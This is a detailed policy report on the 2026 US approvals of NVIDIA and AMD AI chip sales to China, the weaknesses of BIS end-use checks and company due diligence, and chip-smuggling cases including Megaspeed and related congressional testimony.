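These seven buyers account for 572,000 of the approved chips. Tencent and ByteDance each received approval for 75,000 chips from NVIDIA and 75,000 from AMD. The repeated figure suggests that BIS capped each buyer at 75,000 chips per chipmaker, although the January rule contains no such limit. Under such a cap, a buyer could double its allowance by ordering from both companies.

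At least 225,000 of the approved chips were AMD chips for Tencent, ByteDance and DiDi. If these were all MI325Xs and BIS applied the 50 per cent cap to them, AMD would need to have shipped at least 450,000 MI325Xs to American customers before it could export them all. Outsiders cannot easily confirm whether it did, because AMD reports revenue rather than the number of chips it sells.

The committee objected most to who the buyers were. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called that share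 "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review.

However, a buyer's presence on the Pentagon's list does not mean that the sale broke the January rule. The rule does not refer to that list, and BIS applies the Entity List and its own definitions of military users. The Pentagon also added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. The approvals are better evidence that US agencies disagree about which Chinese companies are dangerous than of a failure to follow the rule.

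BIS approved about 26 per cent of the chips companies requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything they received. But the low rate could also mean that BIS cut the quantities without examining the buyers closely, which would fit the repeated figure of 75,000. The committee found that every application from NVIDIA and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the rating could not help officials tell risky buyers from safe ones.

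### Approved companies with empty offices

The most serious doubts concern two little-known companies, New Matrix and Maginfra. In *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish version of a New York Times investigation, Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) report that the Trump administration cleared New Matrix earlier in 2026 to build NVIDIA's chips into AI computers. When the reporters visited its registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, they found an empty grey shell with cables hanging in place of lights. New Matrix was 17 months old, and the building's directory did not list it.

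Chinese company records link New Matrix's owner to a private equity fund that Washington put on a trade blacklist in 2024, according to *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the investigation. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund, but no government has confirmed this. The New York Times had published similar findings about Maginfra in September. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that executives at the two companies often had links to firms that the United States had sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military.

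The ownership records are more troubling than the empty office, because they raise the question of who would control the chips. A young business may register one address and work at another, so an empty office does not prove that it smuggles chips. Reporters found these warning signs with a street address and public records, which BIS could also have consulted before it approved the company.

New Matrix's role as an assembler also exposes a gap in the January rule. The rule requires the exporter to describe the KYC procedures and physical security of the final recipient (the "ultimate consignee"), but not those of an assembler that holds the chips first. The assembler only has to fall outside the categories of military, weapons-related and listed parties that the rule excludes.

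A link to a blacklisted fund would not necessarily put New Matrix in one of those categories. Even the Affiliates Rule, which the truce suspended, would have covered the company only if listed owners held at least half of it, and the published accounts do not establish a stake that large.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House committee, said NVIDIA's own applications named both New Matrix and Maginfra. He called them "fake companies" and suspected they were fronts for smuggling. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the New York Times she was concerned that neither the Commerce Department nor NVIDIA was checking that companies followed the licence terms. New Matrix and Maginfra did not reply to questions from CNBC.

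### The replies, and the chips that shipped

A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several government agencies take part in licensing decisions, and that Congress had received information about both refusals and approvals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said that he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). Both accounts could be true, since officials can consult another department and then ignore its advice.

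NVIDIA's spokesman, John Rizzo, said the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The company said its shipments were legal and authorised by BIS, and AMD said it follows US export law. In these replies, neither company said what NVIDIA or BIS knew about New Matrix and Maginfra at the time of the applications.

On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his assessment covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

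Sales then picked up in the quarter to 25 October, when NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. That was about 2 per cent of NVIDIA's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. By early November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne.

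The sales and storage figures are hard to reconcile. Sales of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would mean a price of $4,000 each, but an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. NVIDIA may not have recorded most of the sales in that quarter, or the estimate of the stock may be too high. Excluding AMD's share, BIS could have approved at most about 655,000 NVIDIA chips by May, so the stock in Hong Kong would be more than nine-tenths of the approved total unless BIS granted more licences later. US officials should be able to resolve the discrepancy because exporters declare their shipments to the government, but the public cannot see those declarations.

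On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. NVIDIA also left those sales out of its forecast for the following quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). After the committee published the licence records two days later, Bessent said that no further restrictions on NVIDIA's exports to China were necessary (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

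Existing buyers are still bound by their commitments despite NVIDIA's halt. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, and BIS still has to find out whether they are keeping their commitments about who uses the chips.

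## Official inspections and company checks

BIS can find out what a buyer did with its chips mainly by sending an officer to inspect them or by relying on the seller to have asked the right questions.

### How an end-use check works

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry by officials to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as declared. Officials carry out a pre-licence check before the goods leave to establish that the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification afterwards to establish what happened to the goods.

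According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS export compliance specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations. They then notify an export control officer, usually a BIS employee at an American embassy or consulate, who visits the buyer and tries to account for the goods.

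Checking AI chips would mean finding the servers, comparing serial numbers with the shipping papers and asking who uses them. The last step is the hardest, because a chip training a weather model looks the same to an inspector in a data centre as one training a targeting system.

The specialist then recommends one of three ratings to a supervisor.

| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next |
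|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is complying fully with the licence and the rules | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of a breach, such as diversion or unauthorised use | Open an investigative lead and put the buyer on an internal watch list |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish, for example because the buyer refused access or could not be found | Put the buyer on the watch list |

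The watch list triggers closer scrutiny of later licence applications. BIS can also put a company on its public Unverified List, which names foreign firms it has been unable to check. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that company, and must get a signed statement from it before shipping even goods that need no licence. The listing adds little by itself for advanced AI chips, which already need a licence. It matters more as a warning to sellers and a step towards the Entity List.

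### Visits in China

Beijing had long been reluctant to let foreign officials inspect companies on its territory. In April 2004 the Commerce Department and MOFCOM set up a procedure for such visits in an exchange of letters known as the End-Use Visit Understanding. BIS sends its request to MOFCOM, which arranges the date with the company, so the company knows about the visit in advance. MOFCOM officials accompany the American officials on the visit. Visits in Hong Kong follow a separate arrangement.

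BIS also uses MOFCOM's paperwork. For most licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, the exporter must obtain, through the buyer, a MOFCOM statement that identifies the end user and the intended use. The ministry therefore has a record of what the buyer promised before BIS asks to visit.

The understanding gave BIS no remedy if MOFCOM failed to arrange a visit. Visits on the mainland largely stopped during the pandemic. On 7 October 2022, the day it announced the first AI chip controls, BIS adopted a new policy. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS asked for it, BIS would begin adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days passed without a check, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. A Chinese company could now be listed because of its government's delay, which gave it a reason to press MOFCOM for a visit.

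BIS put 31 Chinese organisations, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, on the Unverified List the same day. MOFCOM soon began arranging visits again. That December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from the list after completing checks, and it removed another 27 in August 2023. BIS moved YMTC to the Entity List but gave a different reason, the risk that YMTC would supply companies already on that list.

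The inspector general's figures for mainland China and Hong Kong show the change. They count the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved, some of which did not take place.

| US fiscal year (from 1 October of the previous year) | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 10,300 |

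The number of verifications almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began six days before the new policy. The policy probably explains only part of the increase, since China also lifted its pandemic restrictions in December 2022. The right-hand column makes coverage look thinner than it is because it counts all exports, including goods that nobody needs to inspect. The share of advanced chips that BIS checked could be much higher.

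China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can still delay end-use checks. Neither government's summary of the truce mentions these checks, so the United States could not easily call a delay a breach.

### Officers, money and unfinished checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 560 applications. A pre-licence visit to New Matrix's registered address would have shown that the building was empty, as reporters later found.

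Export control officers carried out about 88 per cent of the checks, or some 1,620. BIS has had around a dozen such officers in recent years, an average of more than 130 checks each per year, often spread over several countries. Other officials also carry out checks. In a review of firearms export monitoring, GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that some checks were done by staff of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes American exports. BIS had given these staff no guidance, so it could not be confident that they were qualified or impartial.

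In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security requested $239.2 million for defence-related activities, about double the $117.4 million that Congress provided for 2024. This category covers the review of sensitive licence applications as well as end-use checks and other enforcement, so the figure overstates the enforcement budget. Congress may also approve a different amount.

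BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted significant staff turnover at the agency between the start of 2025 and mid-2026. An agency can add staff while others leave, and new officers take time to learn the work.

More staff alone would not fix the problem the inspector general found. Of the 642 verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over the five years, 99 were still open long after specialists should have closed them. In 23 cases, nobody had done the check. In the other 76, specialists had missed BIS's deadlines of ten days to submit a favourable result and five days to submit an unfavourable one. Half had been open for more than a year.

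Because of the delays, specialists had not put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list in 13 cases, and in five they had not opened the investigative lead that BIS's guidance requires. Officials could therefore handle a company's next licence application without being warned that it had failed or avoided an inspection. BIS's managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because their case-tracking software cannot send reminders. Seven weeks earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) had found in an audit of controls on Russia and Belarus that BIS lacked detailed written procedures for end-use checks.

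Kessler, the head of BIS, accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion that enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The auditors replied that the checks are BIS's primary means of verifying that buyers have not diverted exported goods. BIS also cites indictments and fines, but these punish violations already found.

The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (August 2025) requires BIS to report annually to congressional committees on end-use checks. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains that the reports must also cover certain licence applications involving the Entity List and the Military End User List, which names companies that supply foreign armed forces.

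### What 20 visits can reveal

If 5 per cent of the sites holding licensed chips are diverting some of them, and BIS picks 20 sites at random, the chance that none of the 20 is diverting chips is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. The chance of including at least one diverter is therefore about 64 per cent. BIS would need to visit 59 sites to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

An officer can visit a diverter without detecting the diversion. If advance notice allows half the diverters to avoid detection, the chance of catching at least one diverter in 20 visits falls to about 40 per cent. If it allows four in five to do so, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A company with two data centres could also truck servers from one to the other and show them twice, unless the officer recorded the serial numbers or colleagues visited both sites on the same day.

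Twenty clean visits would also be limited evidence of compliance. If 14 per cent of all sites were diverting and inspectors never missed a diverter, all twenty visits would still be clean about 5 per cent of the time.

BIS uses intelligence and shipping records to choose which companies to check. This should improve the odds of finding a violation, but because the sample is not random, the results cannot be used to estimate how common violations are. If a third of the suspicious companies failed, the failure rate among ordinary buyers would still be unknown.

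BIS may not need to sample companies for the H200, because seven large buyers account for most of the chips it had approved by May 2026, and it could ask to visit all of them. Within each data centre, an officer could check a random sample of serial numbers. If 5 per cent of 10,000 chips were missing, checking 59 serial numbers would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. This might take a day, provided the company lets the officer choose the numbers and open the servers.

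### What a seller must know

A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence can face a civil penalty even if it did not know it needed a licence. If the company lawfully sells the chip to a customer in, say, Malaysia, and the customer then sends it on to China, the company's liability usually depends on what it knew.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is very probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to look. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators quoted BIS's warning that "self-blinding", or taking steps to avoid bad information, does not protect a company and would count against it in an enforcement case.

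A red flag is any sign that goods may be headed for a forbidden place, user or use. BIS's general examples include a customer who will not explain what the goods are for, a product that does not suit the buyer's business, and a freight company named as the final destination. For AI chips, BIS has added signs such as a data centre whose operator cannot show that it has the electricity and cooling to run the chips ordered. A seller who sees a red flag must ask more questions, and must hold the shipment or go to BIS if the answers do not resolve the doubt, but the red flag does not itself prohibit the sale.

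Fines for export violations can be large. In July 2025, BIS fined the design-software company Cadence $95 million for exports to listed Chinese organisations. In February 2026, it fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for supplying a listed company.

### NVIDIA's due diligence

NVIDIA often sells through server makers and other intermediaries, so its invoices can be a poor guide to where its chips are. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, uses the company's filings to show that it billed customers in Singapore for $23.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, or 18 per cent of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 per cent. NVIDIA explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing. This is an ordinary business practice, but it adds a step to tracing the goods.

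American officials and lawmakers repeatedly criticised NVIDIA's customer checks in 2026. In March, after prosecutors charged three people tied to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, had misled officials with his remarks about smuggling, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). In the letter that quoted BIS on self-blinding, the senators also argued that NVIDIA could not outsource its duties, and that if it could not keep track of chips bound for Southeast Asia, it was unlikely to meet the requirements for chips going straight to China. By October, US officials had also pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence, according to Dent's *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting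 Worse* (2026).

The most detailed evidence concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that American investigators suspect of smuggling NVIDIA chips into China. NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions from two House committees on 2 December. AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the transcript. NVIDIA reviewed Megaspeed in 2023 and accepted it as a customer, without concern about its lack of revenue or its ownership structure.

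Later, Megaspeed refused to let NVIDIA into its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks. Teter put the company on a "no-sell" list and told Huang "right away", but NVIDIA did not tell the US government. Megaspeed lost one supplier, but if it had refused an export control officer, BIS's procedures would have called for an "unverified" rating and an entry on the watch list.

Teter responded to the wider criticism by saying that NVIDIA cannot know where its products end up. He compared them to Dell laptops and to the Toyota pickup trucks that Islamic State fighters acquired. He said he did not know, even now, that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Asked about the Super Micro charges, he said he did not know what the case had to do with NVIDIA.

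The comparison with Toyota is partly fair, since a chip has no built-in tracker and the EAR do not require a seller to track each one indefinitely. But it does not answer the complaint about 2023, because NVIDIA could have asked, before selling anything, where a new cloud company with no revenue was getting the money to buy large numbers of expensive chips.

NVIDIA has since tightened its checks. It sent inspectors to customers in Asia, telephoned others to check that they were real businesses, and cut its list of authorised buyers there by more than half, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Prickett (2026) reported in *Nvidia clamps down on export rules* that NVIDIA's board created a committee in November to oversee export controls. The size of the cut to the list suggests that the earlier checks were too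 lenient, although NVIDIA may have dropped some honest customers as a precaution.

Company checks work only if officials act when the checks fail, and the Megaspeed case has raised doubts about that too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times account that Teter emailed the BIS agents investigating Megaspeed in August 2025 and told them Kessler had given NVIDIA permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to handle the case by the book, according to a Commerce official. Some officials still feared that the contact had tainted the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports a broader accusation from insiders, with one source saying that cases had "died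 inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI.

### ZTE and the monitors inside a Chinese company

American-appointed monitors stayed for years at ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker in Shenzhen, whereas a visiting officer sees a company for a few hours. In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American equipment to Iran without licences and to obstructing the investigation. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, of which it would owe $300 million only if it broke the terms. BIS also imposed but suspended a seven-year ban on exports to ZTE. A federal judge in Texas put the company on probation and appointed James Stanton, a Dallas lawyer, to monitor it.

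ZTE had assured BIS that it was disciplining 39 employees over the affair. When BIS asked for details in early 2018, the company admitted that it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses and had not sent the reprimands it had described. BIS imposed the ban that April for the false statements about discipline, not for a new shipment to Iran. ZTE could not make its phones and network equipment without American parts, so within about three weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

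Xi then asked Trump to look into the case, as Trump later acknowledged. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business quickly. In June the Commerce Department agreed to replace the ban with a $1 billion penalty, another $400 million in escrow, and a new board and senior management. ZTE also had to accept, for ten years, a team of compliance coordinators chosen by BIS and answerable to it. BIS lifted the ban in July, three months after imposing it.

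The new terms were in some ways stricter than the old ones, and they gave BIS a source of information inside ZTE that it has never had at an ordinary Chinese buyer. But they also showed ZTE and other Chinese companies that an appeal from Xi could reverse BIS's most severe penalty.

The monitors' effect is hard to judge because their reports are confidential. Stanton had been in place for about a year when the false statements came to light, and according to the public record, BIS's request for details exposed them, not his work. The judge extended Stanton's term in October 2018 because of those statements. In March 2022, the judge found that ZTE had violated its probation again in connection with an alleged visa fraud, but let the probation end. The public record contains no second Iran scheme from the monitors' time at the company. Monitoring may have prevented one, but ZTE may also have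 been deterred by how close it had come to collapse.

ZTE accepted the monitors because it could not survive without American parts. A Chinese internet company that wants H200s has less at stake, particularly while Beijing is holding up imports. BIS's January 2026 rule also does not require buyers to admit a monitor. Since September 2021, China's Data Security Law has barred companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without Beijing's approval, so a monitor who reported to BIS today might need that approval to send the report.

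## How chips are diverted and how much is known

Smugglers put another company between the seller and China because sellers and inspectors can examine only the direct customer. American prosecutors have explained this method well in court papers from a series of cases since 2025, but nobody can work out from those papers how many chips have reached China.

### An ordinary sale with a false customer

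Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks lawful. NVIDIA or another chip designer sells chips to a server maker, which builds them into computers and sells those to an intermediary (a trading or cloud company). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) compares four federal cases and finds the same steps in each. The intermediary buys the hardware, its paperwork names a customer that will never receive it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the hardware on to China.

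Nobody in the supply chain sees a diverted server's whole journey. The manufacturer knows who paid for the server, and a customs officer in Malaysia knows that it arrived with matching paperwork. Neither learns that it was shipped on to China unless someone later checks whether it is still in Malaysia. Chinese customs officers could see it arrive, but they are not responsible for enforcing American export law.

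The first sale of a diverted chip may take place within the United States. A seller needs no export licence to supply another American company, so it has less reason to ask where the goods will end up. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Texas company called Hao Global, bought NVIDIA chips from a supplier in North Carolina and then sent them abroad under false descriptions such as "adapter modules". In a letter of 12 November 2026, senators urged the Commerce Department to close related gaps involving smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

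Sellers could have spotted some of these intermediaries. One, in Tampa, was called Janford Realtor, a name suggesting an estate agency. The US attorney in Houston called another intermediary, Hao Global, a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". A basic check of accounts or premises would have raised questions about why either company needed data-centre chips and how it could pay for them.

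Such checks are less useful when the seller's own people are involved in the diversion, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors say three defendants, including company co-founder Wally Liaw, sold $2.5 billion of servers to a firm in Southeast Asia, which forwarded $510 million worth to China. The defendants also allegedly set out bogus equipment to pass audits. If so, an auditor who counted machines would have found nothing wrong.

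The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has responded by checking exports earlier on the route, through a new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) justifies the requirement by these countries' "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies and their subsidiaries in the five countries are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules. Smugglers could still move to a sixth country, though the rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the list.

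### The American prosecutions

The table gives the main cases of 2025 and 2026, with the figures prosecutors put forward.

| Case | Hardware | Value | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | H100s and other NVIDIA GPUs | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | Four people charged, November 2025 |
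| Hao Global, Houston | H100s and H200s | $160 million, including attempted exports | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, October 2025; two others charged |
| Super Micro | Servers with B200s and H200s | $510 million sent to China | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | Servers | $300 million | Greg Lui charged, October 2026 |

Hsu's guilty plea settles his part in the Houston case. Where the table lists only charges, the figures are what prosecutors alleged when they brought the case, and a court may arrive at lower figures.

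On 8 December 2025, prosecutors made public the Houston case, which involved charges of smuggling H200s. Trump announced the same day that NVIDIA could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The change of policy did not help the defendants, because exporting an H200 without a licence was illegal in early 2025.

Dennis counts eleven defendants and about $974 million across the last four cases, but the dollar total mixes different measures. The Tampa figure is money received, the Houston figure includes chips that never left the country, and the Los Angeles figure is the full value of the alleged scheme. The Super Micro case alone accounts for more than half of the total.

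The government's own count is higher. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported seventeen defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. The statement does not list the cases, and its dollar figure may include all $2.5 billion of Super Micro's sales to the intermediary, although prosecutors allege that only about a fifth of that hardware went on to China.

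### Megaspeed

The case that has drawn the most attention in Washington concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that NVIDIA accepted as a customer in 2023. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware through its affiliates by November 2025, making it the largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). In early December 2026, the case was still a criminal investigation into whether some of that hardware went to China.

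| Date | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US Commerce Department | Opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Singapore police and customs | Open their own investigation into possible false declarations |
| May 2025 | US Commerce Department | Asks NVIDIA for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS, with Singapore officers | Carries out an end-use check and interviews Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive |
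| Early 2026 | Indonesian police | Raid a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS | Adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List |

After the check in June 2025, the Justice Department took over the American investigation. Neither department has said whether the officers found the chips they were looking for, which is the main thing an end-use check is supposed to establish. 17 months passed before BIS put the company on the Entity List.

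Even then, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion, without saying that diversion had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which quotes the rule. BIS can list a company on that basis, whereas prosecutors would have to prove a crime. Exporters now need a licence to send the seven any item subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The listing will make it harder for Megaspeed to get spare parts, but NVIDIA had already stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the listing cannot recover any chips already diverted.

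One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. Apex's listing does not restrict Alibaba itself, and even the suspended Affiliates Rule would have extended restrictions only from a listed company to the firms it owns. BIS had approved 75,000 advanced chips for Alibaba by May 2026, and that November it blacklisted the Alibaba subsidiary over diversion risk.

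Indonesian police found empty server racks and no GPUs, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The empty racks don't show whether the chips were moved or never arrived, but import records and serial numbers could help settle this. Malaysian police have been investigating alleged diversion of NVIDIA chips since April 2025. The country's home minister would not say whether they had found supporting evidence, according to *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (Malaysiakini, 2026).

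Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does act when companies break its own laws against fraud and false declarations, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its police are investigating what Megaspeed told suppliers when it bought servers, so neither a conviction nor an acquittal would necessarily show whether any chips reached China. Singapore is also working with the United States on enforcement and checking end users and documents, according to Wong's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

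Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has described its activity as "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). On 12 November the company announced that an American law firm would count all its GPUs and review its compliance with US export law.

That count could be useful if the law firm published serial numbers and locations, because NVIDIA or the server makers could then identify the missing chips by checking their sales records. A bare statement that Megaspeed had complied would be much less useful, since Megaspeed is the firm's client. The company has also been hard to find. Liang reports that its sole director's whereabouts are unclear, that journalists could not get into its registered address, and that an interior design firm occupied its parent company's address.

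### What Congress is asking

Lawmakers want to know who in the government and at NVIDIA knew about the suspicions, and whether anyone slowed the investigation. According to EconoTimes, senior Democrats on two House committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for records by 1 December on whether NVIDIA contacted investigators and whether officials halted the inquiry or handed it over. A Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent to NVIDIA, which would help show what the company was told (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

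NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at an NVIDIA customer. The company reinstated him later that month after Trump intervened. US officials suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). The relationship matters for export compliance because his own staff had to vet her company.

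### How Jensen Huang's account changed

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". As Caro recounts, he pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system, a computer the size of a large cabinet, weighs nearly two tonnes, and added that buyers monitored themselves carefully. Such a system is too heavy to smuggle by hand, but a freight company can ship it, and the servers in the American cases travelled as cargo.

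Huang has since told senators that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). So when he made the remark, he knew that officials suspected a major customer. He may have meant only that nobody had shown him proof, but anyone relying on his assurance would have wanted to know about the investigation.

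In a written statement for House investigators on 1 December 2026, Huang said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips. The Senate wording describes Huang's belief rather than Megaspeed's conduct, so it would still be true if investigators proved diversion. Hanson compared the two texts and found that Huang had also dropped an assurance that he believed NVIDIA had complied with all applicable export control laws.

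Huang went further at the Senate hearing on 3 December, telling the committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He described the supply chain as vast and complicated, with "sources of leakages". NPR called this his first public acknowledgement that NVIDIA's chips had been smuggled into China. He had apparently conceded as much in private two days earlier. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had agreed under oath that some chips had been diverted.

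Senators disagreed with Huang about why his account had changed. In her opening remarks, Elizabeth Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he had concentrated on engineering and had not seen NVIDIA's place in geopolitics clearly enough "until recently". In the House, he answered many questions by saying that he did not know or could not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

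Huang still maintains that NVIDIA never sold restricted chips to a buyer it believed was sending them on to China or planning to. That defence is incomplete, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. A sincere belief that a customer was honest helps NVIDIA only if the company first asked reasonable questions.

He also testified that NVIDIA had found no evidence that chips sent to Malaysia had been diverted, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). Three days earlier, a company that builds servers with NVIDIA's chips had reported something hard to reconcile with that testimony.

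### Evidence from inside China

The company was Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. It checked its records for the serial numbers of AI servers with banned NVIDIA chips that had reportedly been found in Shanghai. The numbers matched shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Huang may have been talking about other machines, or NVIDIA may not have looked at these.

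Serial-number tracing is strong evidence because it connects a particular machine in China to a particular sale. It does not identify who moved the machine, since the Malaysian customer could have resold it. It also depends on someone in China getting close enough to read the serial number and being willing to share it. Gigabyte had recorded the serial numbers at the time of sale, but nobody could use those records until the servers were found in China.

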